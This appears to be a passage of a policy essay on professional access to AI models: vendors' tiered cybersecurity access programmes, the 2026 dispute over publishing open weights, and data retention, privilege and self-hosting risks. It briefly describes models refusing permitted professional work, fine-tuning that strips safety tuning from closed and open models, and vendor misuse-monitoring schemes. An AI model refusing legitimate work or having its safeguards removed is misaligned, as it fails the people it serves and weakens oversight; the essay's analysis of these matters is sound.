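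On 6 October Anthropic combined the two schemes into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Individuals can join the lowest tier, Defense Access, with a paid account, a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Companies supply their registration details and confirm that they meet certain security standards.

Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation. A company's in-house team must prove that it has a serious security programme and skilled testers, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth together with the US government.

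| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is meant for | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Newest models keep standard safeguards |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | No authorised attacks |
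| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | 25 users |

Anthropic prohibits some requests in all of its tiers, including help with extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data. It also warns approved users that they may still run into refusals for permitted work. Its programme page does not give the number of members.

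### Versions for governments

OpenAI has separate terms for a government version, Government Trusted Access for Cyber. It covers defensive work on an approved government mission, on government systems or on infrastructure that a government has confirmed needs protection. Contractors can use it for that work but not for their own corporate security. OpenAI forbids offensive operations, so an intelligence agency could use the scheme to protect its own network but not to break into other networks.

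Anthropic lets government red teams, which test their own side's systems by attacking them, apply for Red Team Access. Applicants must name the team and its leader, give its approximate size and show that its members are competent. But in October, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because those customers might repurpose what they get. OpenAI lists defence and law-enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users, so a company that builds tools for the police may have a better chance of getting access from OpenAI.

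Neither arrangement gives public bodies much help with work other than security. A police unit investigating child abuse or a benefits office investigating fraud can join to protect its computers, but membership won't make the model refuse fewer questions about the evidence in a case.

### Verified access in an emergency

After the break-in, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access and investigated the attack with the company. It also encouraged other defenders to apply.

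Vendors can reasonably answer the complaint that this came too late. OpenAI's scheme had been open since February and Anthropic's since April, and both covered vetted security teams. If Hugging Face had joined one in the spring, a model might well have read the attacker's log without refusing. A company could follow Hugging Face's advice to prepare early by applying for verified access as well as by downloading weights.

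A company that applies during an attack is in a worse position. In December Anthropic aimed to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, down from seven business days in October. That is quick for a background check, but slow for a company responding to an intrusion. Hugging Face finished its whole analysis in hours. The target for Red Team applications was two weeks, and high demand was making them take longer.

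Individual experiences vary widely. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Another researcher, who works for a large company, also passed Anthropic's check immediately but could not join OpenAI's scheme as an individual. OpenAI rejected the account even though the identity check succeeded, and support staff said they could not escalate the case. The researcher's forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, is only one complaint, but an automated error like this would be disastrous during a break-in.

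Vendors can move faster when they choose to. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use, along with Daybreak access and technical help. The teams checked code and tested repairs while water service continued. A dental practice hit by ransomware probably can't count on the same attention.

### Small firms and work for clients

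An independent researcher can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but a penetration tester who works alone and applies as an individual cannot get the higher tier from either company. Anthropic will consider a small testing firm without formal accreditation if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. These are reasonable ways to check that a business is real, but they exclude a good tester who set up a firm last month.

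Restrictions on client work are another obstacle, because most security consultancies work almost entirely for clients. Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own systems. To use the relaxed model for a client, a firm must apply again for each service it offers, which takes about a week. Its own staff must also operate the model and review the results. OpenAI lets members test other parties' systems with explicit permission, but does not let them give clients access.

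Small organisations may do better to buy products built on commercial models than to use a model directly. OpenAI says its partners have built more than 35 products and services on Daybreak models, and in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) it presents such partnerships as a way to reach more organisations. A clinic with no security staff would get more from one of these products than from an unrestricted model that nobody there knows how to use.

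OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over about six months. Water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and nonprofits get priority, starting in the United States. Anthropic's newer programme sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure and offers open-source projects free security scans. These programmes address the shortage of money and expertise, which self-hosting tends to make worse, but they depend on the two companies continuing to fund them.

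### Users outside the United States

Both schemes are open to non-Americans. UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* names Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and Telefónica among the European members of OpenAI's scheme. It also warns that companies which rely on such programmes for critical defence will depend on an outside provider's rules.

The June order against foreign users of Anthropic's models showed how serious that dependence can be. The order came ten days after Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion, and approved partners lost access to Mythos 5 no matter how thoroughly Anthropic had vetted them. Verification can persuade a vendor that a foreign hospital is trustworthy, but a government can still cut the hospital off because of its nationality.

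Companies with international staff had a related problem. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. A London law firm with lawyers from thirty countries could have to decide which of them may use a research tool based on their nationality.

Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. This is a sensible precaution against hostile governments, but it means that an honest security team can be rejected because of where it works, whatever evidence it provides about its own conduct.

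### Professions outside the schemes

All of this wider access is for people who do security work. A criminal barrister, a forensic psychiatrist or a reporter investigating a trafficking ring would gain nothing by applying. A vaccine researcher wouldn't either, because Anthropic's biology safeguards stay in place at every tier.

Extending verified access to some of these professionals looks quite feasible. Many countries keep public registers of doctors and lawyers, so a vendor could verify them more easily than it can verify a penetration tester. Anthropic already runs several verification programmes through the same portal. Journalists would be harder to verify, because in many countries anyone can be one and requiring a licence would threaten the press.

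Vendors would also have to decide which restrictions to relax. Security work divides fairly neatly into tasks such as analysing malware and testing a server, whereas a barrister may need a frank discussion of a stabbing one day and of drug dealing the next. Both requests are more believable if the vendor knows the user is a barrister, but the vendor still doesn't know which details the case requires. For now, a barrister whose request is refused can explain the purpose and try again, switch to another vendor, or use an open-weight model.

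## The dispute over publishing model weights

That barrister can turn to open-weight models only while companies keep publishing them, and in July 2026 the US government seemed ready to interfere. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Four days later the press reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Much of the American AI industry objected in a public letter. Anthropic also opposed a ban but refused to sign the letter.

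### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that first appeared with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model and that the letter never mentions China.

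OpenAI signed the open letter within about a day. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published on 25 July, lists it among 32 signatories. Google had signed by 26 July, when ITHome's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) counted 50. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 by 2 August. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

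Like advocates of self-hosting, the signatories argue that open weights let organisations keep their own data and avoid being tied to one supplier. They add that competition between many developers and hosts lowers prices for everybody, including people who never download a model.

Supporters of publishing weights argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Hugging Face's July investigation is a good example. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many researchers can examine published ones. If everyone relies on a few closed models, one breach or shutdown affects many people at once, as Fable's customers found in June.

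The signatories compare this scrutiny to that of open-source software, where many people look for flaws and fix them. The comparison is only partly right, because a company that runs an unpatched web server mostly endangers itself and so has a reason to install the fix, while a criminal benefits from keeping an old model with weak safeguards.

The signatories admit that once weights are released, they are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still think prohibition is the wrong response and want protections that address "real and demonstrated harms". But they offer no evidence that openness helps defenders more than attackers, a claim Amodei disputes.

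### Anthropic's reply

In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not affect the people he worries about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

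He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military power or repression. Publishing weights makes little difference to that risk, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. His secondary fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may be riskier for these dangers, because they are so hard to guard, monitor or withdraw.

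Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, because defenders would have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine and give it to millions of people. He presents this as a worry, and wants tests before release to determine whether it is justified.

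He therefore supports mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also supports limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already described the testing in June. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

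The government could act on an open-weight model only before its publication, so Anthropic's proposal would prevent some publication even though it is not a ban on open models. Masnick (2026) complains in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". That seems too strong, because the small model that mySociety uses to sort letters would probably never come near the threshold, although Kimi K3.1 Pro well might.

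The larger difficulty is that Moonshot and Z.ai are in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) provides a little support for this. In a speech in Shanghai the day after Kimi K3's release, Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source, but also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

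### Limits above a capability threshold

Some people would let developers publish most models but not the most capable ones. Their best argument is that a developer who withholds a safe model by mistake can still publish it later, but one who publishes a dangerous model can't take the weights back. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls release "potentially catastrophically irreversible" because people can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model.

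*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness for releasing models, with a risk assessment to decide which tier suits each model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a similar proposal and argues that developers should not make this decision alone. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it and concluded that the model was no more dangerous than those already available. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

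The essay calls OpenAI's standard a moving target. If every developer may publish any model that is no more dangerous than those already available, each slightly stronger release raises the limit for the next, and nobody ever has to decide whether the overall risk has become too high.

The think tank would set stricter conditions for more capable models and give the weights of some only to verified users. This might suit a large hospital group, which could pass a background check and then run a strong model privately. But the weights would be only as secure as the least careful organisation holding them, and a single leak could make them available to anyone, like those of an ordinary open-weight model.

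In reply, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that any rule that discourages open development needs evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. Many calls for restriction rest on speculative projections, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders unclear. Asking for evidence before limiting what everyone may use is fair, but with pandemics the first convincing evidence could be an attack, so test results may have to be enough.

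### Keeping Chinese models out of American business

Two Republican U.S. House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, object to Chinese models in particular. They say that building products on these models threatens critical infrastructure, and in April they opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

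The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee starts with Huawei. American phone companies, mostly small and rural, bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into a product, and the buyer may never learn where the model came from.

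They also expect the low prices to end. Chinese developers are losing large sums with state support, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and brings the Party's ideology, along with security weaknesses, into foreign systems, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

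The comparison with Huawei is weaker for a law firm that runs Qwen on its own server, because the firm sends no data to Alibaba and would keep its copy of the model if Beijing stopped exports. The chairmen's stronger argument is their finding that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Running the model on its own server would not protect the firm from a fault in the weights.

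They also describe break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from American companies would not have stopped that attacker. The break-ins are an argument against publishing such models anywhere, but Congress cannot prevent a Chinese company from publishing them.

An American firm that gave up Chinese models today would lose some capability, because the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months, by Raschka's estimates. In their first group of recommendations, the chairmen propose building an American alternative, which the July letter also supports. Under Hedlin's detailed plan for doing so, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers who deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety.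 The closed laboratories would also sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models.

Trump administration officials have discussed a milder measure. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan to make companies that use Chinese AI disclose it on their websites. The plan would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service.

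### Does restriction miss its target?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that limits on publishing weights address the wrong weakness. People who favour limits fear that users will train the safety tuning out of a downloaded model. But in 2024 Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten training examples and for less than 20 cents. The method also worked on Meta's open-weight Llama-2. Gomes concludes that the weak point is access to fine-tuning, which vendors of closed models also sell.

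Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, also argues that restricting the publication of weights would move risky activity to places with less oversight. Organisations in many countries can't train a large model and have little suitable hardware, but a published model that runs on an ordinary server lets them use AI without sending data abroad. Without such models, they would turn to foreign cloud services, unofficial tools or providers outside Western rules.

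There is little evidence that this would happen. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. People clearly get around workplace bans, but we can't infer from this how many attackers or hospitals would obtain a strong model if nobody had published it.

There is also a good reply to the argument about fine-tuning, which is that customers fine-tune closed models on the vendor's machines. The vendor can inspect the training examples, test the altered model, monitor its use and withdraw access. It can also refuse to offer fine-tuning on its strongest models. A developer that publishes weights gives up all of these options, which is why Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, looks for other points at which governments can still act. Qi's experiment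 showed that OpenAI's checks were poor at the time, but a vendor can improve its checks.

Gomes grants that the openness that gives countries independence also lets users remove safeguards, and proposes building controls into chips. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and report regularly to an authority. The most capable models would run only as approved copies. This rule would end free copying of the strongest weights, so in practice Gomes is close to the people who want a threshold. The records would probably not cover the removal of a model's refusals, which takes far too little computation to count as a large training run. Gomes acknowledges that older chips would remain outside the system for years.

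### What each side stands to gain

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on. As OpenAI and Anthropic look for alternatives to those chips, users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). Replit, another signatory, builds its products on other companies' models and would like cheaper ones.

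The Chinese business reporter 吕 (2026) adds in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also rents out computers for open models, so it can profit from both. Meta can weaken its rivals' subscription businesses by giving models away. The venture capital firms that signed invest in start-ups that could never afford to train a large model themselves.

Anthropic sells only closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models, though he accepts that it would shield American AI companies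 from competition. But the restrictions on chips and distillation that he supports would also slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

OpenAI and Google depend on closed models too, and they signed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position, which is true of Nvidia but not of these three. Forlini guesses that OpenAI fears the government will decide which models companies may offer. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, was missing from the early lists and has since published its own open-weight model. The Chinese developers want customers abroad, and American developers of every kind would gain if Congress drove the Chinese ones out.

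### The facts in dispute

Whatever anyone's motives, the danger of publication depends partly on marginal risk, the harm that published weights add to what people could already do. If a competent attacker can do nearly as well with older models and a search engine, a threshold on publication burdens honest users heavily and protects few people. Both the marginal risk and the balance between attackers and defenders may differ between hacking and biology, so someone could consistently support open models for security teams and strict limits on models with advanced knowledge of virology.

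How much warning closed models provide also matters. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is neutral about open weights, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years, and that if they were safe, people could use them during that time to prepare for a dangerous open model. The House chairmen write that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to six months, so the length of the lead has changed less than how dangerous a model five months behind can be and whether defenders can repair enough in that time.

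The argument that mistakes are irreversible would be much weaker if developers could build safeguards that survive publication. Amodei mentions promising research on such safeguards, in which Anthropic and AE Studio train models in separable parts.

People also disagree about how Chinese developers caught up. The House chairmen attribute much of their apparent progress to distillation from American models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judges that distillation contributed little, if anything, to that model, and Moonshot credits its own design. A crackdown on distillation would leave professionals with weaker Chinese models to download if the chairmen are right, but would change very little if Moonshot is right.

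A firm that already runs one of these models most urgently needs to know whether the weights contain behaviour that its tests have missed, which the chairmen think is possible. The firm can look for such behaviour in its own work, for instance by giving a Chinese and an American model the same files, but finding nothing would not rule out a fault that appears only in circumstances it did not think to test.

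## Does running a model yourself keep confidential data safer?

A firm might accept some uncertainty about a model's weights if running the model in-house kept its clients' confidential data safer. How much safer depends on the vendor contract the firm would otherwise sign. Depending on the contract, a vendor may discard a prompt as soon as it has answered, keep it for a month, or, in rare cases, keep it for two years.

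### The path of a prompt

When a defence lawyer pastes a client's account of a killing into a commercial system, an encrypted connection protects the text on its way to the vendor, but the vendor's servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. While the model writes its answer, the account sits in readable form in the memory of another company's computer. Ordinary commercial contracts affect only what the vendor does with the text afterwards.

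The vendor usually saves the conversation in a log so that it can look for misuse. Businesses often connect their own software to a vendor's models through an API, an interface for programs. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and they may contain the prompts, the answers and the classifiers' results. Some features make further copies. A file that the lawyer's software uploads stays until someone deletes it or it expires. If the model fetches a web page, the website's owner may record which page it was.

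A vendor's employees rarely read customers' confidential text. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot by default open stored conversations with the company's strongest models. If an automated system flags a conversation as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. A small law firm probably has weaker controls on its own files. But a safety system might flag a client's account of a killing, so criminal lawyers have more reason than most to care about these reviews.

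Stored conversations are also potential evidence. A court can order the vendor to hand them over, or to keep them longer than it promised.

### What each contract changes

Consumer subscriptions offer the least protection. Anthropic stores conversations on all its consumer plans, including the most expensive. Business contracts offer more protection. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data without permission.

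A customer with stricter needs can ask for zero data retention, under which the vendor does not store prompts or answers once it has replied. The vendor has to approve the customer first. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists many features that zero retention doesn't cover. For example, Anthropic keeps large batches of requests for 29 days and data from its code-running tool for up to 30. Zero retention also doesn't cover the ordinary chat windows of Claude Teams and Claude Enterprise, or Claude for Excel. A law firm could therefore negotiate zero retention for its document-review software while its lawyers' everyday chats are still stored on Anthropic's servers.

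Developers can easily use an uncovered feature by mistake because Anthropic does not reliably block these features. The developer gets an answer as usual, and the data falls under that feature's own storage rules. Hospitals are better protected because, under Anthropic's contract for American patient data, the API rejects most requests that use an uncovered feature. However, that contract allows data to be stored, with encryption, access controls and audit logs.

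Even with zero retention, Anthropic may keep data if the law requires it, and may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse and keeps suspected matches for manual review, regardless of the contract. This policy is hard to object to in general, but it matters to investigators and lawyers who lawfully handle such evidence.

Where a provider stores data is a separate question from how long it keeps it. OpenAI lets approved customers choose where it stores their data, for a 10% surcharge on newer models. Its European region covers both storage and processing, but its British region covers only storage, so a London firm's prompts may still be processed abroad.

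### The retention dispute of 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers from those models for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and customers could not opt out. Nothing changed for older Claude models, so customers who wanted to keep zero retention had to use a less capable model.

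Anthropic said it needed to keep data to spot misuse spread over many requests. It later added that thieves had stolen business customers' credentials, and that it struggled to detect such thefts without monitoring traffic over time. This is a plausible reason to keep data for a while, but it is less clear why the vendor has to be the one keeping it, and that became the main point of the dispute.

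Businesses that used Claude through a cloud company had a further complaint about data sharing. Amazon Bedrock lets customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud, use models from many developers, and some teams had chosen it to keep their data in AWS. But AWS's *Data retention* shows that Bedrock at first offered Fable 5 only to accounts that had turned on a setting for sharing data with the model's developer. Three days later, the US government's order took Fable 5 offline, and InfoQ (2026) advised anyone who had turned on sharing for a whole account to restore the old default. Otherwise, the account would still allow sharing even though Fable 5 was unavailable.

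Customers in regulated industries had practical objections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Many of these businesses also work under rules about who may see legally privileged material, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. An Anthropic reviewer would not have been allowed to see this material, however careful Anthropic was.

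On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models, and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's data-logging requirement in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. The next day, AWS removed from its terms the language about transferring customers' content to Anthropic, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

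The 30-day data retention rule is still the default for Fable, up to the current version, 5.2, so the headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Anthropic gave eligible organisations zero retention for their internal work until the new scheme was ready, but this did not cover a solo solicitor with a consumer subscription.

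### What Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does

The scheme is running as a public beta, only for eligible organisations. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported the launch on 24 November, and Anthropic's documentation now lists it as an alternative to the older zero-retention contract. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the scheme is available through Anthropic directly, AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service to follow.

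With all its privacy options turned on, it works roughly like this:

1. The customer sends a prompt, and the model answers it on Anthropic's or the cloud company's servers as before. The usual classifiers still check it.
2. A record of the conversation goes to storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's key. Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copy after the transfer.
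3. Automated systems search recent records for patterns such as a long attempt to build a cyberweapon or signs of stolen credentials.
4. If they find one, the customer's security team receives an alert. The alert contains no prompts or answers, so the team looks those up in its own records and decides what happened.

Customers have to turn on the storage, the encryption key and the fully automated review separately, so a firm that signs up may not have all three. Anthropic charges nothing for the scheme, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage. Customers also lose some features, such as submitting new batches of requests and using the agents that Anthropic hosts.

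This arrangement answers the objection about reviewers well, because a bank's own cleared staff do the reviewing. Anthropic's or the cloud company's machines still have to process the conversation once to answer it and again to monitor it, and the customer has to trust that no person there reads it. The scheme also creates an archive that a firm with ordinary zero retention may not have had, and an opponent in a lawsuit can ask the firm to produce it. Lawyers have reason to ask Anthropic whether the two-year exception for flagged conversations applies here, because it appears under a heading that covers every arrangement but is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep no copy.

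OpenAI's version of zero retention also requires customer-controlled storage. But OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It may then keep their conversations on its own infrastructure, and its staff may read flagged conversations if OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. For a hospital, zero retention is therefore a contract term that can change during a project.

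### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A vendor's promise to delete data can also fail because of a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the customer. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as possible evidence. The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary API use, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero retention.

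OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement that the judge approved the following month. OpenAI still had to keep the conversations it had already set aside. The court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

Removing names may not be enough to protect a doctor's patient or a lawyer's client, since the facts of an unusual case can identify the person. Self-hosting would have kept a professional's conversations out of this dispute entirely, but so did using a commercial service with zero data retention. The dispute harmed users who had relied on deleting their conversations.

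### *United States v. Heppner*

A case decided a month later dealt more directly with legal secrets. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that prosecutors were targeting him, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not asked him to, though he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, and his lawyers argued that prosecutors should not be allowed to read them.

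Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled for the prosecutors. American law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Rakoff found at least two parts of that definition missing:

- **No lawyer.** Claude is not an attorney, and Rakoff thought this alone was enough to defeat the claim.
- **No confidentiality.** Under the consumer privacy policy that Heppner had accepted, Anthropic could collect prompts and answers, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

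Heppner's lawyers also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a court case. Rakoff held that it did not apply, because Heppner had acted on his own and the reports did not reveal his lawyers' strategy.

Some of what Heppner typed into Claude had apparently come from his lawyers. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if this information was privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This may worry clients more than the main ruling, because a client who pastes a solicitor's letter into a consumer chatbot to have it explained might lose protection that the letter already had.

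Self-hosting would remove the confidentiality ground, because if Heppner had run Qwen on his own laptop, no company would have received the text and no privacy policy would have applied. The argument in the footnote would fail too. But Qwen isn't a lawyer either, and Heppner would still have been working without his lawyers' direction.

Using a local model might have given Heppner one more argument. Rakoff distinguished the documents from confidential notes that a client writes to show a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. A local model involves no third party, so a defendant could say that the output was simply a set of notes. It is unclear whether a judge would agree, given how much weight Rakoff put on the absence of a lawyer.

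The court left open most of the questions that matter to professionals, including how privilege applies to a lawyer's own use of AI or to use under a business contract that forbids training and disclosure. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told their client to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as something like a trained assistant working for them. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the case to mean that AI use always forfeits privilege, and Proskauer's *SDNY Addresses Privilege and Work Product Implications* (2026) stresses that the case concerned a consumer product. A business contract would probably support a stronger claim to privilege, since Rakoff relied heavily on the consumer terms.

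In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refusing to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material from her use of AI. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the two decisions and describes *Warner* as protecting AI-assisted work product. Differences between work product protection and attorney-client privilege help reconcile the rulings. In civil cases, the work product rule protects material that either a party or their lawyer prepares for the case. Attorney-client privilege is much easier to lose than this protection, which sharing usually forfeits only if the material is likely to reach the opponent.

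Commentators disagree about whether a chatbot is more like a person or a word processor. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company for courts, criticised *Heppner* in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling. Rakoff answered that using a cloud word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, because privilege depends on a trusting relationship between people. That is a good answer for a document that was never privileged, but a weaker explanation of why putting privileged notes into software should destroy their protection. That loss of protection would be very hard to explain if the software ran on the lawyer's own machine.

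### Duties in law and medicine

Professional rules generally allow outside AI services but make the professional responsible for choosing them carefully. American lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. In a 2024 formal opinion, the American Bar Association advised them to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what its users type. The association added that a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough to establish that consent.

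An American hospital has to sign a contract, known as a business associate agreement, with any company that handles patient records on its behalf. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer one. If the hospital runs the model itself, it needs no such contract with a model vendor, but it still has to secure the server, control who sees the records, track access and assess the risks.

### How self-hosted models leak

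Unprotected servers are common. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or in a small office, asks for no password, but by default it accepts requests only from the same machine. If a user opens it to the network so that colleagues can reach it, and the firewall lets the traffic through, anyone on the internet can use it. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama machines in 130 countries. On nearly half of them, the model could use tools, for example to run code or call other programs.

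Many of the exposed machines probably belong to hobbyists, so the count doesn't measure how often law firms leave a model exposed. A stranger who reaches a firm's model can ask it questions but can't necessarily read past conversations. The danger is much greater if the firm has connected the model to its case files. Keeping the server on a private network and requiring a login prevents most of these problems and costs very little.

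Conversations also leave traces on the user's own equipment. The program that runs the model may save nothing, while the chat interface keeps a history so that the user can return to earlier work. Backups then copy that history. A firm that chose self-hosting to avoid a vendor's 30-day log can easily end up with a five-year log of its own, perhaps without anyone deciding to keep it. Staff should check what each program saves and set a date for deleting it.

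A system's administrator can usually read all the data on it. Large vendors can afford to restrict and log their employees' access, but in a small practice one person may run the server, the backups and the log of their own activity. A divorce lawyer's colleagues may also be far more interested in the files than a stranger at Anthropic would be.

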